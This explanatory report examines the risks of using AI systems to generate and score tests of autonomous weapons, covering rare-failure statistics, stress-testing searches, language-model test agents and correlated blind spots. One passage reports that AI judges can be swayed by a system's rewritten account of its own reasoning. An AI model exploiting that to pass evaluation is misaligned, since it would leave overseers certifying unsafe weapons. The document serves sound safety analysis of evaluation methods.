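# Risks of using AI systems to test and evaluate autonomous weapons

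## What does testing an autonomous weapon involve?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some missile-defence systems and attack drones can already work this way. The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats it and also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one means of carrying out that task. An autonomous weapon could in principle run on hand-written rules instead. The weapons that are hardest to test rely on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data.

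Test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting data on a system's behaviour and using the data to judge whether the system is fit for its purpose. Armed forces and their suppliers have begun to give parts of this work to AI, including choosing test conditions and scoring results. If the AI overlooks the conditions in which the weapon fails, a pass is weaker evidence than it appears to be that the weapon is fit for its purpose.

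Testers also distinguish between verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification and the system suit the real task. A drone that recognises 98% of the vehicles in an agreed set of images may pass verification. But it fails validation if the enemy uses camouflage netting and the set contains no vehicles under netting.

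Developmental testing takes place during design and looks for faults. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of real users under realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for combat. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the service long ran the two phases without overlap. An aircraft that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed went to front-line units. The committee judged that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons for some 70 years but fails for AI.

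### One test, taken apart

One example of an autonomous weapon is a small attack drone with orders to find a particular vehicle and to break off the attack if civilians appear. The drone is the system under test. A test of it has six parts, and AI can do at least some of a person's work in each.

| Part | In the drone test | Can AI do a person's job here? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Find the assigned vehicle; break off if civilians appear | Partly. A language model can draft and tighten the wording, but people decide what the weapon must do |
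| Scenario | The vehicle stands on a village road at dusk, and two people step out from behind a wall eight seconds before impact | Yes. Software that chooses or writes test conditions is a test generator |
| Table of runs | Each row fixes the light, the weather, the number of people and the moment they appear | Yes. The generator can also pick which combinations to run |
| Simulator or range | A virtual village, or a real drone over a closed range with dummies | In simulation, largely. A live range still needs crews and safety officers |
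| Oracle | A rule, person or model decides whether the drone behaved correctly | Yes. An AI model in this role is an AI judge |
| Verdict | Fit, unfit, or fit within stated limits | It can draft the report. An official still has to accept the risk |

The Department of Defense describes several steps between simulation and live testing. The cheapest is simulation that runs faster than real time and can take the software through trillions of scenarios. Next, the software runs on the drone's own processor to check that it decides quickly enough. A real drone then flies while computers feed it simulated targets, flies fully live on a closed track, and finally joins an exercise with the people who would use it. The cheaper methods can cover many conditions because they simplify, but this makes them less accurate. The department therefore recommends alternating between large batches of cheap runs,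 which show roughly where the drone starts to fail, and a few expensive runs, which check whether those results are right. When the two disagree, the fault is usually in the cheap model, so engineers fix it and run the batch again.

The oracle, the means of judging whether the weapon behaved correctly, is often hard to establish. Suppose the drone breaks off its attack. If it mistook a row of fence posts for people, it should have carried on, but a flight log that ends with the drone turning away doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) addresses the same problem in self-driving cars, where a safety monitor can overrule the car's planned move. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct how the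 drive would have gone without it. In the paper's worked example, the assessor also sets the rule for determining the correct answer beforehand, independently of the monitor's own score.

In the same work on cars, Salako and Muhammad compared records that give the type of each failure (a false alarm or a missed danger) with records that give only the number of failures. They found that records with only the number can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They did not study weapons, but the finding matters for the verdict on the drone, which can fail in the same two ways. The consequences differ more for the drone, because turning away needlessly wastes a sortie, while missing a civilian may kill that person.

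### Why autonomy strains the method

Before an autonomous weapon can be tested, someone has to write down exactly what it should do, including what people would take for granted. A soldier can understand the order "break off if civilians appear", but a tester has to ask whether a face at a window counts, how a civilian with a shovel differs from a soldier with a rifle at 400 metres, and what a drone should do when it is too late to turn. The Department of Defense illustrates the problem with a robot arm that must pick up a tool and avoid everything else. Engineers who try to specify this behaviour end up with conflicting requirements, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", or with a list of objects to avoid that can never be complete. If they remove whatever seems untestable, the remaining goal is too general for designers or testers to work from.

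There are also too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Weather alone includes temperature, cloud, rain, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun, and testers must also consider terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy tricks. The Department of Defense puts the total at "billions to trillions of combinations". Fifteen factors with four settings each are enough to make about 1.07 billion combinations, and twenty make about 1.1 trillion. Testers have always had to sample, and statisticians have good methods for choosing a small set of informative runs. Those methods work best when the system behaves smoothly between the tested points, so that passing at noon and at dusk is evidence that it would also pass at four in the afternoon.

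Machine learning weakens that assumption. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and the models are complex and opaque. Testers then struggle to generalise from their test runs to untested conditions. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vision component that may appear to recognise stop signs but in fact reacts to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It would pass every test with a red stop sign, and nobody would find the mistake by reading the code, because the pattern came from the training data. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also identifies the lack of explainability and the sensitivity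 to training data as the features that distinguish these systems from earlier weapons.

The software also keeps changing. Older military software was upgraded in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time to test in successive stages. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He argues that without them, a model goes stale or the adversary learns to corrupt it. But each update produces a somewhat different weapon. The National Academies recommended a new operational test before any substantive update to an AI system that can lead to lethal effects. The committee added that a smaller test in a realistic simulation could be enough, and that later versions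 would mostly need less testing than early ones. That seems sensible for small changes, but it can be hard to tell beforehand which changes to a learned component are small.

Finally, tests of crewed aircraft implicitly rely on the pilot to notice problems and correct for them, but an autonomous weapon has no operator to do this. The Department of Defense says this shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested a dogfighting program in a real aircraft with a safety pilot on board after it had beaten a human pilot in simulation. The pilots kept switching it off, often because of the manoeuvres that had excited the developers, Josh Wallin of CNAS said at an event reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Their reaction does not prove that the manoeuvres were dangerous, but an armed drone has nobody on board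 to decide whether to switch the program off.

Operators also find new uses for old weapons. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. With an autonomous weapon, testers will probably have to show that a new use is safe.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

How many runs without a failure does it take to show that failures are rare? Let p be the chance that the drone fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

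(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a weapon has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications, and said it holds when n is above 30. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths has shown only that the death rate is probably below 1%.

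Showing that the drone's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test runs with no failures. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in that many runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs with no failures.

These figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the 3,000 runs to about 4,700. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on checking software that learns by trial and error, shows the same growth for a looser target, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. A simulated walking robot needed 45 runs to meet that target with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

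Automated testing is attractive because it can save a lot of time. At ten live flights a day, 3,000 flights take 300 days. A simulator that runs a hundred one-minute flights at a time finishes them in half an hour. Scoring also takes time. At five minutes per recording, a person needs 250 hours to score 3,000 recordings. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which covers testing AI systems in general, says that labelled test data usually take so long to obtain that its method works best together with generated simulations. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 runs are also evidence only about the version of the software that was tested. If the software changes every week, testers have to repeat the runs every week, except where they can argue that the old ones still count. Under Directive 3000.09, testers are to use automated tools "whenever feasible" when they recheck safety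 features after a software change.

But the bound holds only if the runs are independent draws from the conditions the weapon will meet. Suppose the drone fails to notice civilians one time in five when the sun is low and behind them, and 5% of real missions happen in such light. This alone produces a failure rate of 1%. In 3,000 runs that matched real conditions, about 150 would have this light, and the drone would fail in about 30 of them. If the generator never produces such light and nothing else goes wrong, the drone passes all 3,000 runs. The formula then gives a limit of 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is ten times that. More runs from the same generator widen the gap, because they lower the calculated limit without changing the true rate.

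Test runs may also not be independent of each other. If 3,000 runs use the same ten virtual villages, they are closer to ten runs than to 3,000 as evidence about failures that depend on the terrain. Writing about cars, Salako and Muhammad note that one system's successive decisions may depend on each other, so the assumption of independence is "only approximate, at best".

A clean record also means only that the oracle detected no failures. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean runs doubles to 2 in 1,000. If it never recognises a particular kind of failure, the tests put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

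The Department of Defense advises testers to use their expensive runs where they will learn most, and to skip conditions in which the system will obviously succeed or obviously fail. This is the right way to look for faults, but the resulting runs are no longer a representative sample of conditions in the field, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them without correction. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) make the same distinction between finding faults and estimating their frequency in ordinary software. A test that makes an aircraft's terrain warning sound too late proves that the fault exists, but does not show how often it would occur across the fleet. Statisticians can sample the hard cases more heavily and correct for this by reweighting, but only if they know how common each condition is in real use.

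The conditions of use are the hardest thing to know for a weapon. A car maker can record millions of kilometres of ordinary traffic, but the Department of Defense points out that realistic data on how adversaries would behave in a future war do not exist, and that adversaries hide and falsify what data there are. Any figure such as "below 1 in 1,000" for an autonomous weapon therefore rests on a guess about the war in which it will be used.

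### Why testers stand apart from developers

Militaries have traditionally kept the people who judge a weapon separate from the people who build it. The National Academies list independent evaluation among the tasks of operational testing, and the US operational test office is separate from the programmes it assesses. One reason for this separation is that a developer with a deadline and a contract benefits if the weapon passes. Developers also control much of the evidence. The Department of Defense warns government testers that vendors may declare key data proprietary and refuse to share them.

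The other reason is that even an honest developer is likely to overlook the same things in testing as in training. An engineer who did not think of children on bicycles when choosing the training data is unlikely to think of them when writing the tests. Someone new to the project brings a different perspective and may think to ask about them.

Autonomy makes it harder to keep testers separate from designers. Vague requirements and frequent updates are good reasons to involve testers early, and the Department of Defense wants them involved while the requirements are still being developed. Testers who help write the requirements know the weapon much better, but they also come to share some of its designers' assumptions.

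The same trade-off applies to tools. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulators to keep evaluations separate from the developer's goals. CNAS recommends that the department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools to avoid duplicated work. One simulator can meet both recommendations, and sharing it may well be sensible when the test budget is small. But if that simulator renders low sun badly, the developer will train the drone on the error and the tester will evaluate it under the same error, so the test may not reveal the problem.

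## How does AI generate and score the tests?

Testing in a simulator involves choosing which runs to make and deciding what each run showed. Some test generators are search tools, which run a simulation and use its score to pick the next run. Others are large language models, which draft scenarios from documents and a prompt, much as a test engineer would. The search tools are older and have been used at a US Navy test site and in the development of a collision-avoidance system for airliners. Most of the language-model tools are prototypes. Nearly all the published results come from underwater vehicles, civil drones, trucks and airliners, so they are only indirect evidence about armed systems.

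### Searching for the edge of good performance

Test ranges can run very few live tests of an autonomous vehicle and need help choosing them, according to *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017). The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, uses simulation to look for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario produces a large change in the result. Live tests are most informative at these boundaries.

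In their example, an unmanned underwater vehicle has to cross a 2 km area to a waypoint and reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, 400 metres on a side, can each move east or north, so six numbers describe a scenario. Trying ten values of each number would take a million simulations, and one simulated mission can last hours. RAPT therefore works by sampling:

1. An engineer lists what may vary and writes the scoring rules. Here there are two yes-or-no scores, for reaching the waypoint and for getting back safely.
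2. RAPT runs some scenarios and fits a statistical model to the scores. The model, a Gaussian process, predicts the score of any untried scenario and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction.
3. RAPT picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the prediction is still uncertain. Steepness alone would keep the search at boundaries it had already covered, and uncertainty alone would end up spreading the runs evenly.
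4. After many rounds, a clustering program groups the results and returns neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes, which planners can take to the range.

On mathematical test problems with known boundaries, this search covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs that an evenly spread sample needed. But the number of runs still rose sharply when the varying factors went from two to three, and a test of an attack drone over a village has far more than three. Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that the search does not stop the number of runs from growing exponentially as factors are added.

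Noise also makes tests harder to score, because the same scenario can end differently from run to run. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with ocean currents and navigation errors that varied between runs. One scenario ended in full success in one run, a safe but incomplete mission in another, and a complete mission with a safety violation in a third. On artificial test functions, RAPT's advantage shrank as noise blurred the boundary, and with enough noise it spread its runs evenly. Testing a small drone in gusty wind and under jamming is probably closer to these noisy cases.

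According to the 2019 article, the choice of scores also determines which boundaries RAPT discovers, and adding more scores dilutes the search. If nobody writes a score for whether people are near the point of impact, RAPT will not focus its sampling on where that outcome changes.

One of the 2017 authors led the installation of RAPT at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. According to the dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval test facilities used RAPT to find conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour in underwater vehicles, and engineers checked the resulting field tests on real hardware at Keyport. These tests covered navigation and safety and did not involve weapons. *Missile Defense Agency*, an account by the software vendor OptTek, describes a case closer to weapons testing, in which the company built a similar sampler for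 simulations of the US missile-defence system. OptTek says that dense sampling would have needed orders of magnitude more runs than the agency could carry out.

### Searching for the most probable failure

If the environment is hostile enough, almost any system fails. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and a test that finds this has found nothing to fix. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a game in which a learning program controls the environment and plays against the system under test. At each time step t the program chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. Its goal is to

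maximise Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the final state being a failure,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of that disturbance in the current state sₜ. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the maximum is the likeliest path to failure. Suppose the attack drone hits a bystander if a gust (probability 1 in 10) coincides with someone stepping out from behind a wall (1 in 20). Taken as independent, the two have a probability of 1 in 200, and their logarithms add up to −5.3. Another path to the same accident also needs a sensor dropout (1 in 50), which makes it 1 in 10,000, with a sum of −9.2. The search prefers the first path.

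The program learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Its reward for each disturbance is that disturbance's log-probability, and it receives a bonus if the run ends in failure. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the accident was missed. Without that penalty, a near miss and a miss by ten kilometres would receive the same final reward, and the program would learn much more slowly.

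Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software whose internal state the team could not see. The method still worked because the search only needed to control the simulator's random-number generator. This also makes it useful for testing weapons, because vendors often withhold their code.

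The team searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 iterations for each. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of the 100 encounters. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to the first warning. One aircraft then began its climb from below the other, and the system reversed its advice too late. Other failures were less worrying, such as those in which pilots first manoeuvred against the advice, which real pilots normally do not do. People had to sort the failures into these two groups. The ACAS X developers received the results while they were still working on the system, which became the new standard in 2018.

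A variant of the method runs two versions of a system and searches for conditions in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. This variant may be more useful for a weapon whose software changes every few weeks, because it searches directly for what an update has made worse.

Adaptive stress testing also works on mature commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on a self-driving truck's software in a scenario where another vehicle cut in ahead. The tests added noise to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Ordinary random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 simulated runs, which took 26 hours. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about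 two cents each.

But its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. A second method, which trains a diffusion model (the kind of network behind image generators) to produce dangerous noise, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs. Those nine were more varied, and the noise that caused them was far less improbable. In four, the truck could not have braked in time whatever its software did. The team attributed the other five to the planner. An engineer who wants to fix the truck would probably learn more from those five than from another hundred collisions that follow the same pattern.

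### Why a search gives no failure rate

The hit rate of a search, meaning the share of its runs that end in a crash, measures how good the search is at causing crashes rather than how safe the truck is. The same truck crashed in 94.6% of runs in one set of tests and in none of 2,000 runs in another. When Warner and colleagues varied the search's settings, the hit rate ranged from 3% to 100%, although the truck had not changed.

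ACAS X shows the same gap. The search found near-collisions in 18% of encounters. Lee and colleagues also report a conventional simulation study of about six million encounters, which estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 5,700. That study used a later version of the software, so the comparison is loose, but the change in version is unlikely to explain a difference of about a thousandfold.

Importance sampling, the usual way to reweight such a biased sample, estimates the failure rate as

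(1/n) × Σ [1 if run i fails, otherwise 0] × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where p is how often condition xᵢ occurs in real use and q is how often the generator produced it. Take the drone that misses civilians one time in five under low sun, which makes up 5% of real missions. A generator that puts half of 1,000 runs in low sun will record about 100 failures, or 10%. Each of those failures gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the estimate comes out at 1%, which is correct.

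But if 15% of missions in the war take place in low sun, the same 100 failures imply a rate of 3%. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), a paper on finding failures in autonomous systems, notes that realistic testing rarely supplies the probability model the method needs. Warner and colleagues did not measure real sensor noise for their truck either. They used the largest errors that a safety specification would allow. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it does not measure how often the truck would crash.

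The generator also has to produce every kind of condition in which the system fails, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. If q is zero for low sun, there are no low-sun failures to reweight. Thin coverage is nearly as bad. Suppose the generator produces one low-sun run in 1,000, and that run has a weight of 50. If the drone passes it, which happens four times out of five, the estimate is zero. If the drone fails, the estimate is 5%, when the true rate is 1%. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes how poor coverage of the failures makes the weights very uneven and the estimate unreliable.

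### Widening the simulated world

Automatic domain randomization varies the simulated conditions and adjusts how much they vary based on the system's performance. OpenAI introduced it in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. Each property of the simulation, such as friction or the size of the cube, starts with a narrow range of values. The algorithm sets one property to the edge of its range and checks how well the robot does, then widens the range if the robot succeeds often enough or narrows it if the robot does badly.

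For the drone, the wind range might start at 0 to 2 metres per second and widen as long as the drone still hits its target. The range stops growing at roughly the most wind the drone can tolerate, which makes the method useful for testing, although its original purpose was training. An engineer still has to choose which properties to vary. If the list contains only wind, light and fog, the algorithm will never produce smoke. A team that reuses its training ranges as its test ranges will mostly measure how well the drone learned to handle the conditions it trained on.

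Generative models can also control the other actors in a scene. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) takes a model trained to plan a car's route and steers it towards dangerous driving. A person picks which simulated vehicle will be the adversary, simple rules drive the other cars, and the car under test runs a separate planner. Because the adversary reacts to the car under test, a near-crash can develop without anyone scripting it. An equivalent for weapons would be a simulated enemy who adapts to the drone, which is hard to represent well in hand-written scenarios.

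### Language models as test engineers

Someone still has to invent the village, the wall and the two people. The most complete published attempt to give that job to language models concerns small civil drones. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, a system of four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and data.

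The scenario agent takes a request such as "test the ability of a drone to find a missing hiker" and looks up similar cases in a collection of 205 entries on real drone incidents, drawn from British accident investigators, NASA and Wikipedia. It then writes a description of the surroundings, the mission and the properties to test. A person reviews this draft and can ask for changes. Next, a mission agent turns the description into flight instructions, and an environment agent turns it into simulator settings. A rule-based checker sends back scripts with errors, such as a flight above 400 feet or a wind speed outside the permitted range. After the simulation, an analytics agent picks out the relevant flight data, plots them and writes a report on what went wrong. The agents ran on small open models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which are far weaker than today's models.

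The team asked for five scenarios in each of five uses: search and rescue, farming, environmental monitoring, surveillance and package delivery. Two of the paper's authors, both experienced with drones, judged all 25 to be relevant and useful. They reported perfect agreement on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, but kappa is undefined when both judges give every item the same mark. A review that rejects nothing is also little evidence of how good the scenarios are. The judges had helped to build the system, and they had no human-written scenarios for comparison.

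Their comments are more informative than their marks. They praised details that testers often overlook, such as a partial loss of GPS signal under trees. But they also found that many scenarios had a "Similar Flavor". For example, avoiding obstacles while flying through flooded terrain and avoiding them while flying through smoke are both tests of collision avoidance. An automatic measure of overlap had rated the scenarios as fairly diverse, with scores between 0.24 and 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. A batch can therefore score as diverse and still test the same thing several times. The proposed remedy is more precise feedback from the human reviewer.

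All 25 sets of scripts passed the rule-based checks, but the team wrote those rules for hypothetical drones. The paper describes running only one scenario in simulators, a surveillance flight over New York in a 15-metre-per-second wind. Other scenarios included details that the available simulators could not reproduce, such as the movements of a drowning person in a draft for a river rescue.

The team then gave the analytics agent seven flight logs, each with one sensor fault they had planted, and the agent detected all seven. This is a good start, but the test was easy. The questions appear to have been about the sensor that had failed, and the test included no fault-free logs, so it couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. It also covered only sensor faults, so it doesn't show whether the agent would detect other failures, such as an attack drone with working sensors choosing the wrong target.

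Four drone developers tried parts of the system and liked it, especially its help with logs that contain hundreds of data series. One wanted the scenarios to start with a simple flight without obstacles and get gradually harder, so that they would form a proper test suite.

Two members of the same group helped design a successor, *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), in which a language model drafts a scenario, translates it for the simulator, reads the results and proposes the next scenario. If a rescue drone loses its target near dense trees during a gust, the model might suggest a stronger gust or an earlier loss of GPS, to see which of them matters. Every output is a proposal that a developer has to review. When the model explains a failure, it should cite the exact signals and time windows that support the explanation, and offer alternatives when the evidence is ambiguous,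 because language models can give a simple explanation for a failure that had several causes. AutonomyLens is so far a design without experiments, and its estimate that automation could cut validation effort by 50% to 80% comes from interviews with practitioners.

The defence industry is building similar tools. Booz Allen, a consulting firm and defence contractor, has a prototype called the AI-enabled Test & Evaluation Module (ATEM). According to the March 2026 programme of ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a meeting for testing professionals, ATEM takes in mission documents, material on the system under test and a curated library on testing. From these it generates scenarios, "statistically rigorous run matrices" (tables of test runs), recommendations on test strategy and a draft Test and Evaluation Master Plan. The master plan sets out what a US weapons programme will test, when and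 with what resources, so an error in it could affect years of testing.

ATEM also connects to two products from Shield AI, a military drone maker: Hivemind, the autonomy software that flies drones, and Forge, a test service. This connection turns ATEM's test designs into scripts that run in simulation, so a single process can go from the mission documents to a performance evaluation. The programme describes this process as traceable and repeatable, but gives no figures on how good the plans are or how many errors reviewers find in them.

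Shield AI and Booz Allen have close ties. In a March announcement, Shield AI (2025) quoted Booz Allen on its investment in the company, and in June Shield AI (2025) wrote that Booz Allen's engineers were using Hivemind to build autonomy into several kinds of drone and were "accelerating test timelines". This does not make their tests wrong, but the same partnership could end up supplying a drone's autonomy, the test plan and the simulation in which the test runs, which independent testing is meant to avoid. The US Navy has a contract with Shield AI to put Hivemind on a target drone, and NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's air systems command, has reported on a live exercise. The exercise provides evidence about Hivemind's performance as a pilot but not about ATEM's ability to plan tests.

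### Who decides whether the weapon passed?

The search tools score their runs with formulas, such as a check on whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. RAPT combines many such measurements in a tree. A vehicle succeeds at a waypoint if it comes close enough, and at the mission if it succeeds at every objective. Anyone can check a score of this kind by hand. But according to the 2019 article on RAPT, many events are too ambiguous to code and need an engineer's judgement, for instance whether a vehicle was right to abandon its mission and return home. An engineer would also have to judge whether the attack drone was right to turn away from a row of fence posts, and with 3,000 recordings to review, that work limits how fast testing can go.

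To have an AI judge score a test, testers usually write a rubric in ordinary language and give it to a language model with the record of the run. The model returns a verdict or a score. Duvvuru and colleagues evaluated their own system this way, using a second language model to rate how faithful the agents' reports were to their sources. Most of the ratings fell between 0.7 and 0.9, but their paper lists the use of one model to grade another as a threat to the validity of those results.

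*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest discussion of AI judges in a military setting. It covers software that advises commanders, for example on where to send units, rather than weapons. The Pentagon announced such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026 and promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts, but ran no experiments.

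They conclude that established practice rests on eight assumptions, all of which weaken when the system under test is an AI agent that makes plans, uses tools and remembers earlier work. One is that testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample from each. In their example, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit to another area and to move the unit that screens the main attack, which would leave the attack without cover an hour before it begins. If testers group both moves under "unit reassignment" in their table of runs, they may test only the harmless one. Another assumption is that repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process, which fails if the agent carries memories from one run into the next.

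Such systems can reach a correct final answer through bad steps, so the tester has to score every step. Few people have time for that, which makes AI judges attractive. On software tasks, judges that gather their own evidence before scoring have been almost as reliable as humans. Richard and colleagues also gather less encouraging evidence. In a 2025 benchmark by Lù and colleagues, which used expert verdicts as the standard, no judge did well on every type of task. Stronger models have come out since, so that result may be out of date. Two findings from 2026 are harder to dismiss. Judges changed their verdicts when testers reworded the rubric without changing its meaning, and false positives rose by up to 90% when researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions alone.

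The last result matters most for weapons, because it means that what a system writes about itself can sway the judge. Showing the judge only what the drone did, without its explanations, is a partial defence, but it also removes information that could reveal a lucky success. Richard and colleagues regard the judge as a measuring instrument that needs its own validation, and consider its verdicts better suited to "exploration and triage" than to certification, which seems right. In triage, a judge sorts 3,000 recordings so that a person can look at the 100 strangest. That person never sees the failures that the judge classed as ordinary, so someone should also review a random sample of the rest.

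### What is in use, and what the tools are good for

| Tool | What it does | Tried on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | Searches for performance boundaries | Underwater vehicles | Installed at a US Navy test site by 2017 |
| OptTek's sampler | Picks informative simulation runs | Missile-defence simulations | Built for the Missile Defense Agency, according to the vendor |
| Adaptive stress testing | Searches for the likeliest failure | Airliner collision avoidance, self-driving truck | Used in the development of ACAS X; research trial on the truck |
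| Automatic domain randomization | Widens the simulated conditions | Robot hand | Training method that testers can adapt |
| AutoSimTest | Drafts scenarios and scripts, reads flight logs | Small civil drones in simulation | Research prototype |
| AutonomyLens | Drafts, runs and refines scenarios in a loop | Nothing yet | Early design |
| ATEM | Drafts scenarios, run tables and master plans | No test object named | Company prototype, March 2026 |

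These tools are useful because nobody can write enough scenarios by hand, and random sampling wastes most of its runs on conditions in which the system obviously works. The truck is the clearest example. Random runs found nothing in 26 hours, while directed search found hundreds of collisions in a few hours. Search also finds faults that depend on timing, such as two aircraft crossing during a five-second delay, which a person writing scenarios could easily miss.

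The main benefit of using language models is speed. They do the tedious work of turning a test idea into configuration files and reading the logs afterwards, and they can draw on more accident reports than any one engineer remembers. When software is updated frequently, a test that takes weeks to prepare will often be out of date before it runs, so quick, imperfect tests of the current version may be more useful than thorough tests of an old one.

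A failure found in this way is also easy to check. Adaptive stress testing returns the exact sequence of random numbers that led to the crash, so an engineer can replay it, decide whether it is realistic and fix the cause. The engineer can do this even if the search was biased or badly tuned. The quality of the search matters much more when it finds nothing. In 82 of the 100 ACAS X encounters, the search found no near-collision, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the algorithm failed to find one.

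## Why might the tester and the tested system miss the same things?

Every tester misses some failures. A passed test is weaker evidence that the weapon works if the tester tends to miss the conditions in which the weapon fails. Two systems have correlated errors when they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce. A shared blind spot is a condition in which the weapon fails and the tester either doesn't generate that condition or doesn't score the result as a failure.

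### The rate of undetected failure

Let x stand for a condition of use, such as a village road in smoke. Let f(x) be the chance that the weapon fails in that condition, and m(x) the chance that the tester misses such a failure. The chance of an undetected failure there is f(x) × m(x). Averaging over all conditions, each weighted by how often it occurs in use, gives

E[f·m] = E[f]·E[m] + Cov(f, m),

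where E means the average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the tester tends to miss more where the weapon fails more. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if the tester is at its best where the weapon is at its worst.

Suppose the attack drone meets ordinary conditions on 95% of its missions and smoke on the other 5%:

| Condition | Share of missions | Drone fails (f) | Tester misses the failure (m) | Undetected failures, as a share of all missions |
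|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| Smoke | 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.60% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.0295 | 0.0875 | 1.65% |

If the tester's misses were unrelated to the drone's failures, the drone would fail undetected in 0.0295 × 0.0875, or 0.26%, of cases. The actual rate is 1.65%, about six times higher, and nearly all of these failures occur in smoke. The tester misses 56% of this drone's failures, even though its average miss rate is below 9%.

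Knowing the tester's average miss rate does not help much. The tester catches failures in 1.30% of missions. An official who corrects that figure for the average miss rate of 8.75% gets an estimated failure rate of 1.43%, about half the true rate of 2.95%.

Suppose the tester instead handles smoke well but misses 80% of failures in heavy rain, which also occurs in 5% of missions but does not make the drone more likely to fail. The tester's average miss rate is still 8.75%, but undetected failures drop to about 0.19% of missions. This is a ninth of the earlier figure and lower than it would be if the tester's misses were independent of the drone's failures.

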